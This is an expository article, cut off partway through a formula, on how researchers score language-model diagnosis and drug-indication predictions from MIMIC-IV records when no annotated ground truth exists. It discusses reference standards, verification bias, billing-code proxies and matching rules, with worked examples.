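# Evaluating predicted diagnoses when no annotated ground truth exists

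## What a predicted diagnosis is checked against, and what hospital records leave out

A predicted diagnosis is a computer program's answer to the question of which disease a patient has, or which disease a doctor was treating with a particular drug. Researchers now often get these answers from large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text. They can read a patient's records and reply in ordinary sentences. To measure how often the replies are right, researchers need something to compare them with. This is easy when clinicians have already gone through the same records and written down the correct answer for each patient. Researchers call these correct answers annotations, or labels, and count how many of the program's answers match them.

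Often nobody has annotated the hospital records with the correct diagnoses. Hospitals keep records to treat patients and to get paid, so doctors, nurses and billing clerks never had a reason to write down the answers to many questions that interest researchers. Researchers then use a substitute, such as billing codes, a panel of physicians or a second language model, each of which has its own errors.

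### What MIMIC-IV contains

Much research on hospital records uses one database, MIMIC-IV (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care). It contains de-identified records of 364,627 people who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit of the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2008 and 2022 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, *MIMIC-IV*, 2024). Of these, 223,452 had at least one hospital admission, for 546,028 admissions in all, and the other 141,175 only visited the emergency department. The current version is 3.1, from October 2024. PhysioNet, the platform that distributes the data, still pointed to that version in the download instructions in its *2026 News* (2026) in November 2026.

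| Part | What it holds |
|---|---|
| hosp module | Laboratory results, microbiology cultures, drug orders and administrations, billed diagnoses and procedures |
| icu module | Infusions, fluid balance, procedures and bedside observations from intensive care |
| MIMIC-IV-Note | Discharge summaries and radiology reports |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | Triage assessments, vital signs and medication lists from the emergency department |
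| MIMIC-CXR | Chest X-rays from 2011 to 2016 |

To protect patients, the database's makers removed names and shifted all of each patient's dates by one random offset. The time between two of a patient's blood tests is therefore still correct, but the calendar year is not. The makers deliberately left the data uncleaned, and implausible values remain.

The free-text notes are a separate download that researchers link to the main database. *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) contains 331,794 discharge summaries, long narratives in which a doctor explains why the patient came in, what happened and what should happen next. The main database held 431,231 admissions at that time, so some admissions have no summary. The 2020–2022 stays were added to the main database only in 2024, after this release of the notes, so they presumably have no summaries either.

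The diagnoses in the hosp module are recorded as codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). According to MIMIC's *diagnoses_icd* page, the hospital bills for these diagnoses at discharge, and trained staff choose the codes after reading the signed clinical notes. Each code also has a rank, which only loosely reflects medical importance. For instance, billing rules require sepsis to be listed second, after the infectious agent. Codes can be wrong or missing for other reasons too, and even a perfect list of codes would leave out some information.

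### One patient, five drugs, no reasons

Take an invented patient, a 74-year-old woman who spends four days in hospital with pneumonia. Her record might include the following.

| Part of the record | Entries |
|---|---|
| Drug list | Ceftriaxone, metoprolol, apixaban, metformin, gabapentin |
| ICD-10 codes | J18.9 pneumonia; I48.91 atrial fibrillation; I10 high blood pressure; E11.9 type 2 diabetes without complications |
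| Discharge summary | Came in with cough and fever. Improved on antibiotics. Known atrial fibrillation, heart rate controlled throughout. Continue home medications. |

A doctor would immediately match some of these drugs to diagnoses: the antibiotic ceftriaxone to the pneumonia, metformin to the diabetes, and apixaban, which prevents clots, to the atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat). These inferences are safe, but the doctor has to make them because nothing in the record links the drug to the disease.

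Metoprolol is harder to match to a diagnosis because it both slows the heart and lowers blood pressure, and she has codes for atrial fibrillation and high blood pressure. The remark about her heart rate suggests atrial fibrillation, but she may have started the drug for blood pressure ten years before her heartbeat became irregular. Gabapentin is harder still. Doctors prescribe it for seizures and nerve pain, among other things, and no code on her list fits. The coder may have left something out, or this hospital's notes may never have included the reason.

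The researcher wants the model to infer that the patient's doctor prescribed metoprolol for atrial fibrillation. The fact a study asks the model to infer is called the *target relation*. The *ground truth* is the actual state of affairs, in this case the doctor's reason for prescribing the drug, whether or not it was recorded. The target relation is different from the list of the patient's diseases, because a model could name all four of her coded conditions correctly and still link metoprolol to the wrong one.

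MIMIC-IV has no column that links each prescription to the reason for it. The *prescriptions* table gives the drug's name, strength, dose, route, start and stop times, and an anonymous number for the prescriber. The *pharmacy* table adds details such as frequency and duration. The closest match is a field named "Indication" (the reason for a treatment) in the *poe_detail* table, which holds extra details about doctors' orders. As of version 2.2, that field had 27,190 entries in a database with more than 400,000 admissions, and the most common entry was "Antibiotics", which is a class of drug and not a disease. A discharge summary sometimes includes the reason a patient takes a drug, but only if its author thought to write it.

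Prescribers outside Boston also often leave out the reason for a drug order. Feather, Appelbaum and colleagues (2023), in *Indication documentation and indication-based prescribing within electronic prescribing systems*, note that numerous authorities recommend writing the reason on prescriptions and inpatient drug orders, but that the practice is still not routine. *Documentation of antimicrobial indication and duration in electronic health records* found a reason on 50 of 136 antimicrobial prescriptions (37%) at one Canadian rehabilitation hospital. Even when the system has a field for the reason, prescribers may enter a wrong one. Feather and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of attempts to get prescribers to record reasons, and the results were less favourable for the accuracy of the recorded reasons than for the appropriateness of the drug orders.

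### Counting right and wrong answers

Research on medical tests has had terms for this kind of comparison for decades, and they apply fairly well to language models. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic accuracy, defines the *index test* as the test under evaluation, which here is the model's predicted diagnosis. The *reference standard* is the best available method for establishing whether the patient has the condition. In practice, it is whatever procedure the study uses to decide what counts as the right answer, and it can be wrong. A reference standard that was never wrong would be a *gold standard*.

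Suppose 200 patients take metoprolol, and a model predicts whether the doctor prescribed it to each one for atrial fibrillation. Suppose for now that a gold standard exists.

| | Reference: yes | Reference: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: yes | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| Model: no | 8 | 102 | 110 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

*Sensitivity*, which computer scientists call recall and which also goes by hit rate, is the share of true cases that the model finds: 72 of 80, or 90%. *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves alone: 102 of 120, or 85%. *Precision* is the share of its yes answers that are right: 72 of 90, or 80%. (Medical papers usually call this the positive predictive value.)

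Precision depends heavily on how common the true cases are. If only 20 of the 200 patients took the drug for atrial fibrillation, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would find 18 of them and wrongly flag 27 of the other 180, so its precision would fall to 40%. Sensitivity and specificity vary less, but Bossuyt and colleagues warn that they also change with how patients present and which tests they have already had, so a figure from intensive care may not hold on an ordinary ward.

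### Three ways for the truth to be missing

The table above needs a correct reference answer for every patient. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, reviewed 209 articles on what to do without one. They distinguish cases where researchers applied a gold standard to only some patients from cases where the reference standard is not a gold standard. The second group includes both references with known flaws and conditions with no accepted reference, which call for different remedies.

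When the truth is known for only some patients, the way those patients were chosen for checking can distort the estimates of accuracy. Suppose the researchers telephone the prescribers about all 90 patients for whom the model answered yes, but about only half of the 110 for whom it answered no. If that half is typical, it contains 4 missed cases and 51 correct answers. Among the checked patients, sensitivity is 72 of 76, or 95%, and specificity is 51 of 69, or 74%, whereas the true figures are 90% and 85%. This distortion is called *verification bias*. Counting each checked "no" patient twice restores the original table, but only because the half was typical. If the researchers had called about the patients with the most puzzling notes instead, doubling would give a wrong answer with no sign of the error.

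Clinicians fairly often check only some of the cases in a dataset drawn from MIMIC-IV, because their time is expensive. For example, MIMIC-IV-Ext-SDBench, published in October 2026 and listed in PhysioNet's *Resources*, contains 488 diagnostic cases from the database. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the test cases.

An imperfect reference causes a different problem. Suppose all 200 patients have a reference answer, but the reference marks only 90% of the true cases and wrongly marks 5% of the others. It then marks 72 of the 80 true cases and 6 of the 120 non-cases, 78 patients in all. A model that makes no mistakes answers yes for exactly the 80 true cases. The reference marks only 72 of them, so the model's measured precision is 90% (72 of 80) and its measured sensitivity is 92% (72 of 78). A worse model that repeated all of the reference's mistakes would get 100% on both.

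If researchers know how often the reference is wrong, they can correct the score. They generally don't know this for the reasons behind prescriptions in MIMIC-IV, and for most of the drugs they have no reference at all. Having no reference is the third situation, in which researchers must build one from weaker evidence or do without. The review's four groups of methods fit the three situations roughly as follows.

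| What is available | Method | What researchers do |
|---|---|---|
| The truth for some patients | Imputation and bias correction | Use the checked patients to estimate results for the unchecked ones |
| | Differential verification | Check the remaining patients with another, usually weaker reference, and adjust for the difference |
| One reference with known error rates | Correction methods | Adjust the index test's scores algebraically |
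| Several imperfect sources | Discrepancy analysis | Send the cases where index test and reference disagree to a further test |
| | Composite reference standard | Combine several tests, leaving out the index test, by a rule fixed in advance |
| | Latent class analysis | Treat the truth as unobserved and estimate the accuracy of all the sources together |
| | Expert panel | Have clinicians decide each patient's diagnosis |
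| No usable reference | Agreement study | Measure how far two methods give the same answers |
| | Test positivity rate | Count how often the index test comes out positive |
| | Validation by another design | Try the test on cases whose status is already known, or in the laboratory |

Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found 51 statistical methods for cases where a gold standard covers only some patients, but only seven correction methods and four approaches that combine imperfect sources. They also found that clinical researchers had used few of the methods, perhaps because the methods are complicated and the statisticians who devise them publish where clinicians don't look.

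The methods also differ in quality. The review notes that experts typically advise against discrepancy analysis because it gives biased estimates. When the index test and the reference make the same mistake, they agree, so the case isn't rechecked. According to the review, agreement studies and positivity rates are too weak to establish diagnostic ability and are best kept for exploration alongside other methods. For example, a model that returns "yes" for 45% of metoprolol patients may be returning it for the wrong patients.

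### What a language model adds to the difficulty

The methods in the review come from evaluating blood tests and scans, where the index test usually gives a number or a yes-or-no answer about a condition named in advance. A language model asked why the 74-year-old takes metoprolol might reply "atrial fibrillation", "rate control", "her heart condition" or "AF, and probably hypertension as well". Before anyone can enter a reply in a two-by-two table, someone has to judge whether it means the same as the reference answer. That judgement has its own error rate, and its errors affect the scores.

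The model can also name any disease, which makes specificity nearly meaningless. If a patient has five of 10,000 possible diseases, a model that names five wrong ones still correctly leaves out 9,990 of the 9,995 absent diseases, for a specificity of 99.95%. Its sensitivity and precision are both zero, which better reflects its performance. Those two measures are more informative for open-ended questions, but both require a complete list of the patient's diseases. If the reference omits the condition the gabapentin was prescribed for, a model that correctly infers it is marked wrong and its precision falls.

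The most serious trouble, I would think for most uses of MIMIC-IV, comes from shared evidence.

The hospital's coders choose ICD codes after reading the signed notes, so when researchers score a model that reads the discharge summary against those codes, the model and the coders have worked from much the same text. Suppose the 74-year-old never had atrial fibrillation, and a doctor copied the phrase from an old chart. The coder bills for atrial fibrillation, the model predicts it, and the researchers count the prediction as correct. A blood test can also share errors with its reference, but a language model can read the same sentence that the reference answer came from.

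Reporting rules give limited protection here. The STARD checklist includes an item on whether the people who applied the reference standard could see the index test's results, and whether those who performed the index test could see the reference results. A study can satisfy this item by disclosing that they could. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of dental imaging, criticizes five reporting guidelines on similar grounds, including STARD 2015 and its 2025 extension for AI tests, STARD-AI. According to the review, researchers following these guidelines should describe the reference method and explain why they chose it, but none of the guidelines includes an item on whether the reference answer was independent of the index test.

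## What "correct" means for a predicted diagnosis

Suppose a researcher could find out everything about the 74-year-old woman who takes metoprolol. Her family doctor started the drug ten years ago for high blood pressure. Last year a clinic mistook harmless extra beats on her heart tracing for atrial fibrillation, recorded that diagnosis, and put her on apixaban. The hospital team trusted the chart and repeated the diagnosis in the discharge summary, and a coder billed for it. She takes gabapentin for nerve pain left over from shingles. The team knew about the pain, but nobody wrote it down.

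A model reads a patient's record and is then asked what two of her drugs are for. It answers "atrial fibrillation" for metoprolol and "nerve pain" for gabapentin. Whether these answers are correct depends on which of five meanings of "correct" we use.

| Meaning of "correct" | Metoprolol: "atrial fibrillation" | Gabapentin: "nerve pain" |
|---|---|---|
| The disease the patient had | Wrong: she has extra beats | Right |
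| What the treating team concluded | Right | Right |
| What someone wrote down or coded | Right | Wrong: no note or code mentions it |
| What the data shown to the model support | Right: the summary names it | Unsupported: the drug also treats seizures |
| Why the doctor gave the drug | Wrong: it was for blood pressure | Right |

The diagnosis written in the notes or coded is the easiest of these to look up, so researchers often use it in place of the others. But even notes and codes can differ. Albassam, Cross and Zhai (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Predicting Unknown Diagnoses from Clinical Notes*, cite a study in which only 78% of coded diagnoses matched the clinical notes. The match rate was 87.9% when physicians chose the codes while writing the note and 44.4% when they did the two tasks separately.

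The diagnosis that the data support depends on which data the model received. Atrial fibrillation is the obvious answer if the model received the discharge summary. If it received only the drug list, metoprolol and apixaban together suggest atrial fibrillation, but high blood pressure plus an old leg clot would explain them equally well.

Studies differ in what they mean by a correct diagnosis, and some score predictions against something other than what they set out to predict. Ma, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *CliBench*, used MIMIC-IV to test whether models can name a patient's discharge diagnoses, which are the care team's conclusions. They scored the answers against billing codes, which they describe as "an estimation of discharge diagnoses". *TWICE* (2026) presents a model that forecasts the course of intensive care patients. It has the more modest target of predicting whether the stay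 will be *recorded* with a diagnosis in a given group. It also reports a separate score for patients with no earlier record of the condition, which is useful because repeating an old diagnosis takes little skill. Albassam and colleagues wanted the reason for treatment, so they asked in their prompt, "what diagnosis is the medication treating in this context?" A model could do well on either of the other two tests and still answer that question poorly.

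### Diagnoses that the text only suggests

A record can suggest a disease without naming it. For example, a patient who sleeps badly and worries all day may have an anxiety disorder, or may be worried about a sick child. Whoever labels the records has to decide whether such text counts as a diagnosis. One recent study had to reverse most of its labels of this kind.

Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, trained a language model on 378,035 notes from family practices. They tested whether it would reveal six sensitive diagnoses, including depression and HIV, to someone who knew a few details about a patient. They used GPT-5 to determine from patients' real notes who had each condition, which gave the reference labels, and to judge whether the notes generated by the tested model disclosed the condition. They instructed GPT-5 to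 label a generated note "positive" if a reader could "reasonably guess the patient has the diagnosis", even from symptoms alone.

One of the researchers then labelled 300 of the generated notes without seeing GPT-5's verdicts. Judged against these labels, GPT-5 had missed no positive cases, but 19 of its 51 positive verdicts were wrong. Eighteen of the 51 were based on symptoms alone, and only three of those were correct. A reviewer therefore checked every positive label in the study that was based only on symptoms, and changed 118 of 186 reference labels (63%) and 890 of 1,084 labels on model output (82%) to negative.

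The reviewer worked from the passages that GPT-5 had cited, so these reversals don't prove that 118 patients were free of the disease. Some may have had depression that no doctor ever named. The review mainly narrowed "positive" to diagnoses that the text discloses, where before it had included diagnoses that the text merely suggests. Either definition can be reasonable, since a privacy researcher may care about disclosure, while a researcher looking for undiagnosed depression wants the suggestive cases. But if a study mixes the two definitions, its score has no clear meaning.

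The instructions also let GPT-5 infer a disease from a medication that treats it, but the review did not cover labels based on such inferences. They can fail in the same way. For example, a labeller who took gabapentin as evidence of epilepsy would be wrong about the 74-year-old.

### Deciding whether two answers match

Even when researchers agree on the right diagnosis, they need a rule for deciding whether the model's prediction matches it. The strictest rule requires the identical ICD-10 code. If the reference is E11.9 (type 2 diabetes without complications), a prediction of E11.65 (type 2 diabetes with high blood sugar) scores zero, the same as a prediction of a broken leg.

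ICD-10 is a hierarchy, so a prediction can get partial credit for matching the correct diagnosis at a broader level. E11.9 is in the three-character category E11 (type 2 diabetes), which is part of a group for all diabetes, within the chapter for endocrine, nutritional and metabolic diseases. Ma and colleagues scored models at several of these levels on 1,081 hospital visits with an average of 13 coded diagnoses each. They used the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, which is low if either one is low. The models have long been superseded, but the pattern in their scores is still useful.

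| F1 score (%) | GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapter | 73.15 | 70.36 | 67.24 |
| Group, such as all diabetes | 55.33 | 49.29 | 48.16 |
| Full code | 27.58 | 17.22 | 19.96 |

The same answers from GPT-4o score 73% or 28%, depending on the level at which they are graded. The level also changes the ranking, with GPT-4 Turbo ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo on chapters but behind it on full codes. *Evaluating Hierarchical Clinical Document Classification Using Reasoning-Based LLMs* (2025) reports a similar drop for DeepSeek Reasoner, from 20% at its third level to 8% at its fifth and finest. A chapter-level score is weak evidence of diagnostic skill, because "some disease of the circulation" is true of many elderly patients and too vague for a doctor to choose a treatment. *GuideSkill* (2026) uses an intermediate level, with a language model judging whether the two diagnoses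 fall in the same three-character category.

Models usually reply in words, so a study that scores codes must first convert those words into codes. When a model answered in ordinary language, Ma and colleagues used a program that represents phrases as lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, and picked the code whose definition was closest to the answer. This method handles many synonyms, but it assigns a code to every answer, even one as vague as "her heart condition", and the score then depends partly on which code happened to be nearest.

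#### Grouped categories

Some researchers grade predicted diagnoses using existing statistical categories. The Clinical Classifications Software Refined (CCSR), from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), sorts more than 70,000 ICD-10 codes into over 530 categories. According to AHRQ's *Clinical Classifications Software Refined (CCSR) for ICD-10-CM Diagnoses*, the CCSR is meant for analysing patterns in the cost, use and outcomes of care. Grading diagnoses is a different task, and the categories suit it better in some cases than in others.

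Type 1 and type 2 diabetes without complications share a category, "Diabetes mellitus without complication". People with type 1 need insulin to live, while many with type 2 start on tablets such as metformin, so a model that confuses them has made a serious mistake. Conversely, two codes that can describe the same kidney disease may fall into different categories. A sample patient in AHRQ's *User Guide* (2020) has both E11.22 (type 2 diabetes with diabetic chronic kidney disease) and N18.4 (stage 4 chronic kidney disease). The default category for E11.22 is "Diabetes mellitus with complication", while N18.4 belongs only to "Chronic kidney disease".

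A code has a default CCSR category but can belong to as many as five categories. E11.22, for example, is also in "Chronic kidney disease", and there are separate categories for type 1 and type 2 diabetes. Matching "by CCSR category" therefore doesn't fully specify a study's rule.

| Matching rule | Type 1 against type 2 diabetes, both without complications | Diabetic kidney disease (E11.22) against stage 4 kidney disease (N18.4) |
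|---|---|---|
| Same full code | No match | No match |
| Same three-character category | No match | No match |
| Same ICD-10 chapter | Match | No match |
| Same default CCSR category | Match | No match |
| At least one CCSR category in common | Match | Match |

*A Two-Level Clinical Novelty Prioritization Framework for Disease Trajectories* (2026), a study of MIMIC-IV, names the merging of dissimilar diagnoses as a limitation of these categories. *TWICE* checks the matching step itself, in a way other studies could copy. Its evaluation ran the patients' real later records through the program that assigns forecasts to CCSR groups. Even with this perfect input, the program recovered only 94% of the true labels in the median group. Scores were lower when the program used only three-character codes, because many CCSR groups separate diagnoses that share the same three characters.

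#### Similar spelling

Fuzzy string matching compares the spelling of the two answers instead of their codes. A program computes a similarity percentage and accepts any pair above a threshold, which Albassam and colleagues set at 60%. One common formula doubles the number of characters that appear in both strings in the same order, then divides by the combined length of the strings, including spaces.

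For example, the reference answer might be "hypertension", which has 12 characters. The prediction "hypotension", which means *low* blood pressure, has 11 characters and shares 10 of them with the reference. The similarity is 20/23, or 87%, so the program accepts the wrong disease. The prediction "high blood pressure" is a perfect synonym, but only five of its 19 characters match the reference in order. Its similarity is 10/31, or 32%, so the program rejects it.

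Moving the threshold can't fix this, since any threshold low enough to accept the synonym also accepts the opposite condition. A list of known synonyms helps. Albassam and colleagues, for example, expanded abbreviations such as "chf" to "congestive heart failure" before matching. But a list only covers the synonyms someone thought to include, and it doesn't separate different conditions with similar names, such as "type 1 diabetes" and "type 2 diabetes", which are 93% similar.

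### When the model names a condition that nobody listed

Suppose a model predicts ten conditions for a patient and six are on the billing list. The other four might be errors or real conditions that nobody coded, and the billing list can't be used to tell which. If all four are errors, precision is 60%. If a clinician examines the patient and finds that three of the four are real, precision is 90%.

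Coders leave out some conditions that a patient does have because the coding rules restrict them to conditions that actively affected the patient's care, as *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (2026) explains. If the 74-year-old has mild arthritis in her hands and nobody did anything about it during her four days in hospital, the coder is right to omit it, but a model that mentions it is still correct.

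Precision against billing codes is therefore best read as a lower limit on true precision, and only if the listed codes are accurate. Ma and colleagues report precision, averaged over the levels of the hierarchy, of 38% for GPT-4 Turbo and 41% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. They suggest that GPT-4 Turbo predicts more diagnoses at the risk of inventing some. The same numbers would result if GPT-4 Turbo correctly predicted more conditions that the coders had left out.

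Sarvari and Al-fagih (2025), in *Rapidly Benchmarking Large Language Models for Diagnosing Comorbid Patients*, concluded that precision was too subjective to report and gave only the hit rate. But a model can raise its hit rate by listing more diagnoses. A model that names 200 common conditions for every patient will find most of the true ones and be useless on a ward. To limit this, Sarvari and Al-fagih capped the models' replies at 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words, and asked for the reasoning behind each diagnosis. That cap still leaves room for many guesses.

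The problem is smaller when the model predicts why a doctor prescribed a drug. The model gives one answer per drug, so it can't improve its score with a longer list, and researchers can report the share of answers that are right. They need to decide in advance how to score drugs prescribed for two reasons. If a doctor chose metoprolol for both a fast heartbeat and high blood pressure, a model that names one will be marked wrong if the reference lists only the other.

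### Diagnoses that could not be inferred

Some diagnoses on a patient's list have no supporting evidence in the data given to the model. Sarvari and Al-fagih point out that their models couldn't diagnose atrial fibrillation because they had no heart tracings. They argue for leaving such diagnoses out of the score. Counting them as misses would penalize the model for incomplete data. Scoring them would also reward guessing, since a model that predicts atrial fibrillation for every elderly patient will sometimes be right. Sarvari and Al-fagih apply similar reasoning to matching. If the data can't distinguish two related diseases, such as an acute and a chronic form, they count either one as correct. They also exclude codes such as homelessness, which aren't diagnoses.

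This argument is fair when evaluating how well a model reasons from the information it is given. It is less persuasive when a hospital wants to know how many of its patients' diseases a system would miss, because a patient with undetected atrial fibrillation is at risk of a stroke whatever the reason for the miss.

The more awkward objection is that the score depends on a reviewer's judgment of which diagnoses could be inferred. Suppose the reference contains 100 diagnoses and the model finds 60. If a strict reviewer rules that 10 of the 40 misses were impossible to infer, the hit rate is 60 out of 90, or 67%. If a more generous reviewer excludes 30, the hit rate for the same answers is 60 out of 70, or 86%.

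Reasonable clinicians will disagree about whether some diagnoses can be inferred from the data. Given the 74-year-old's drug list but no heart tracing, one might consider atrial fibrillation a fair inference from apixaban and metoprolol, while another might call it a guess. A reviewer who knows that the model missed a diagnosis may also be more inclined to believe that nobody could have inferred it. Sarvari and Al-fagih used a language model both to decide which diagnoses were inferable and to judge whether each prediction was right. A safer design would have clinicians mark the inferable diagnoses before any model runs, using only the data that the models will get. Researchers could then publish the hit rate with and without the diagnoses judged not inferable, so that readers can see how much the reviewers' choices affect the score.

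## Billing codes, laboratory values and drug lists as substitute labels

Researchers without annotated answers usually start with a *proxy label*. This is an item the hospital has already recorded, such as a billing code or a blood test result, that stands in for the missing answer. Proxies take little work to obtain and often cover nearly every patient. *MTDiag* (2026), a recent collection of cases for testing language models on diagnosis, takes some of its ground truth from the ICD codes in MIMIC-IV's emergency department tables. The usefulness of the resulting scores depends on how often the codes are wrong and whether the model tends to be wrong about the same patients.

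### How a diagnosis becomes a code

The coders who choose a hospital's billing codes usually never meet the patient. Kim and Ganapathi (2021), in *Read, Attend, and Code*, put a coder's typical pace at 2.5 hospital charts an hour, or 24 minutes per chart, and a chart may cover a stay of several weeks.

Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson (2020) point out in *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard* that coders are not allowed to infer a disease from a test result. If the laboratory reports a very low blood sodium but no doctor writes "hyponatremia", the coder can't add that code. A hurried coder may also overlook a disease that the notes do name.

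Doubtful diagnoses are coded too. Under US rules for hospital stays, coders must treat a diagnosis that the doctor still calls "probable" or "suspected" at discharge as if it were established. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, a practical guide to hospital data, reports that some codes reflect a disease that doctors considered before settling on another. It also warns of upcoding, which means recording a more serious or better-paid condition than the chart supports. Codes generally carry no date of diagnosis, so a model that sees only the first day's data may lose points for missing a disease that doctors discovered in the second week.

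Doctors also list diagnoses in the discharge summary. Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues (2026), in *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, extracted these lists from about 300,000 MIMIC-IV summaries and found an average of 3.3 diagnoses per stay, against 12.4 billing codes. A model that returned exactly the doctor's list would therefore find at most about 27% of the codes on a typical stay. Only 45% of the doctors' diagnoses closely resembled the title of any code from the same stay. Many of the others differed in wording or were single phrases that correspond to several codes, so the remaining 55% is not an error rate.

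*From Documents to Spans* (2026) notes that many codes in MIMIC-IV have no support in the available text, because coders used the full chart and the dataset includes only some of its notes. A model that reads the summary will miss these codes however well it reasons.

### How many codes MIMIC is missing

Nobody has recoded the whole database by hand. Searle and colleagues estimated that recoding MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV from the same hospital, would take two coders about 115 weeks and $316,000. They instead used a program to find disease names in the discharge diagnosis lists, and looked for diseases that the doctor had listed but the coder had not billed. For the ten most common codes, between 0 and 35% of occurrences were potentially missing. For hypertension the figure was 16%, or 3,312 occurrences.

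These figures are rough. A qualified coder and a doctoral student checked samples of the apparent omissions and confirmed 88% of them, so some of the "missing" codes were program errors. But the program read only the diagnosis list, so it could not detect diseases mentioned only elsewhere in the summary. Patients with longer lists also had more missing codes (a correlation of 0.50), partly because they had more codes to miss. Even so, scores against codes may be least reliable for the sickest patients.

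Kim and Ganapathi hired two certified coders to recode 508 MIMIC-III summaries, and the coders found only about 12% of the codes that the hospital had assigned. The coders worked under poor conditions, seeing only the summary and having to pick from a list of 4,075 codes on a web page. Kim and Ganapathi, who work at AKASA, a company that automates medical billing, report that their model found 55%. But the model had trained on 47,724 summaries with that hospital's codes, so it could learn the habits of the hospital's coders. Reproducing a hospital's codes is also a different skill from diagnosing patients.

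Researchers can add further errors when they turn codes into labels. *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies* (2026) traced the origin of eight published labels for MIMIC-IV patients with chest X-rays. A patient counted as positive if the title of any code from one particular admission contained a keyword. The word "tuberculosis" also appears in codes for skin-test reactions and past illness, and only 11.1% of the "tuberculosis" patients had a tuberculosis diagnosis. For fractures, the most frequently matched title was "age-related osteoporosis without current pathological fracture". The admission was often not the one in which the X-ray was taken, and applying the same keywords to each X-ray's own admission changed at least one label for 36.8% of the X-rays.

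### Codes against laboratory values

A few conditions are defined by a blood test value, so researchers can check the diagnosis codes against laboratory results. Guo, Morse and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes*, did this for seven conditions. They used admissions between 2018 and 2022, with 59,298 from the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto (SickKids) and 24,639 of children and 159,985 of adults from Stanford Medicine in California.

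With the laboratory values as the reference, the codes missed about four in five abnormal results but rarely appeared without one (mean sensitivity 0.203, mean specificity 0.984). These means cover the conditions, the three patient groups and several thresholds of severity. The mean kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.213.

The two children's groups had similar ages and lengths of stay, yet their codes differed greatly.

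| Condition | SickKids: abnormal test | SickKids: code | Stanford children: abnormal test | Stanford children: code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute kidney injury | 7.7% | 0.3% | 9.2% | 4.6% |
| High potassium | 9.2% | 0.1% | 6.5% | 1.4% |
| Low blood sugar | 5.1% | 0.4% | 6.5% | 1.7% |
| Low sodium | 6.6% | 0.7% | 16.8% | 2.9% |
| Low neutrophils (a white blood cell) | 7.2% | 1.3% | 7.3% | 3.2% |
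| Anemia | 25.0% | 1.6% | 42.6% | 17.2% |
| Low platelets | 18.0% | 0.3% | 15.6% | 8.7% |

At SickKids, 5,475 admissions had an abnormally high potassium result, but only 38 had a code for it, so the code's sensitivity was at most 0.7%. Because 810 admissions met the threshold for severe high potassium, mild cases don't explain the low sensitivity.

Laboratory labels also have faults. A slightly low sodium result may need no treatment, in which case the coder is right to leave it out, so part of the codes' low sensitivity arises because not every abnormal result is a diagnosis that mattered. Normal ranges also differ between hospitals, and Guo and colleagues note that the same platelet count could be normal at one hospital and abnormal at another. The labels also depend on how often patients are tested. SickKids ran fewer tests per day than Stanford, and a patient who isn't tested can't have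 an abnormal result on record.

The figure of 0.203 shouldn't be applied to other diagnoses. Guo and colleagues chose conditions that a blood test can define, and many of these are complications that doctors correct without naming. Even for one of the seven, acute kidney injury, the estimates vary widely:

- A review of US and Canadian data, which *Optimizing administrative datasets to examine acute kidney injury* summarizes, found a median sensitivity of 29%, with a range from 15 to 81%. One study of patients whose kidney injury required dialysis found 90%.
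- Among Japanese surgical patients the sensitivity was 4.1%, according to *Validation of Recorded Diagnoses of Acute Kidney Injury Among Surgical Patients*. A possible reason is that Japanese hospitals have no financial incentive to record kidney injury as a complication.

Coders are much more likely to record diseases that dominate a hospital stay. *External review and validation of the Swedish national inpatient register* reports that sensitivity was above 90% for heart attacks but low for hypertension. *Developing International Classification of Disease code definitions*, a small Canadian chart review, found that codes caught about 43% of kidney injuries but 86 to 100% of several rarer, more distinctive diseases, such as Guillain-Barré syndrome. This suggests that, for the 74-year-old with pneumonia, a missing pneumonia code would be more surprising than a missing code for hypertension,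 one of the two candidate reasons for her metoprolol.

### Scoring a good model against a bad label

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. The proxy label has the sensitivity of 0.20 and specificity of 0.984 that Guo and colleagues measured, and the model has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. Suppose also that their errors are *conditionally independent*, meaning that among patients with the disease, the model is equally likely to find those with and without a code, and that among healthy patients, its false alarms are unrelated to the label's.

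Under that assumption, the share of patients whom both mark positive is found by multiplying. Of the 100 diseased patients, the model and the label both flag 100 × 0.90 × 0.20 = 18. Of the 900 healthy ones, they both flag 900 × 0.05 × 0.016 = 0.72. (The fractions are averages over many such samples.)

| | Patients | Label: yes | Model: yes | Both: yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased | 100 | 20 | 90 | 18 |
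| Healthy | 900 | 14.4 | 45 | 0.72 |
| Total | 1,000 | 34.4 | 135 | 18.72 |

A researcher who has only the label sees just the bottom row. The model's sensitivity appears to be 54% (18.72 of 34.4), when it is actually 90%. Its precision appears to be 14% (18.72 of 135), when it is actually 67% (90 of 135).

Sensitivity falls because 14.4 of the 34.4 patients with a positive label are healthy, and the model is marked wrong for correctly not flagging most of them. Precision falls because 72 of the 90 patients whom the model correctly flags have no code. A perfect model would score little better. It would flag all 100 diseased patients and no others, but its apparent sensitivity and precision would be 58% and 20%.

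In general, let *p* be the share of patients with the disease, *a* and *b* the model's sensitivity and specificity, and *c* and *d* the label's.

- Both yes = *p* × *a* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*) × (1 − *d*)
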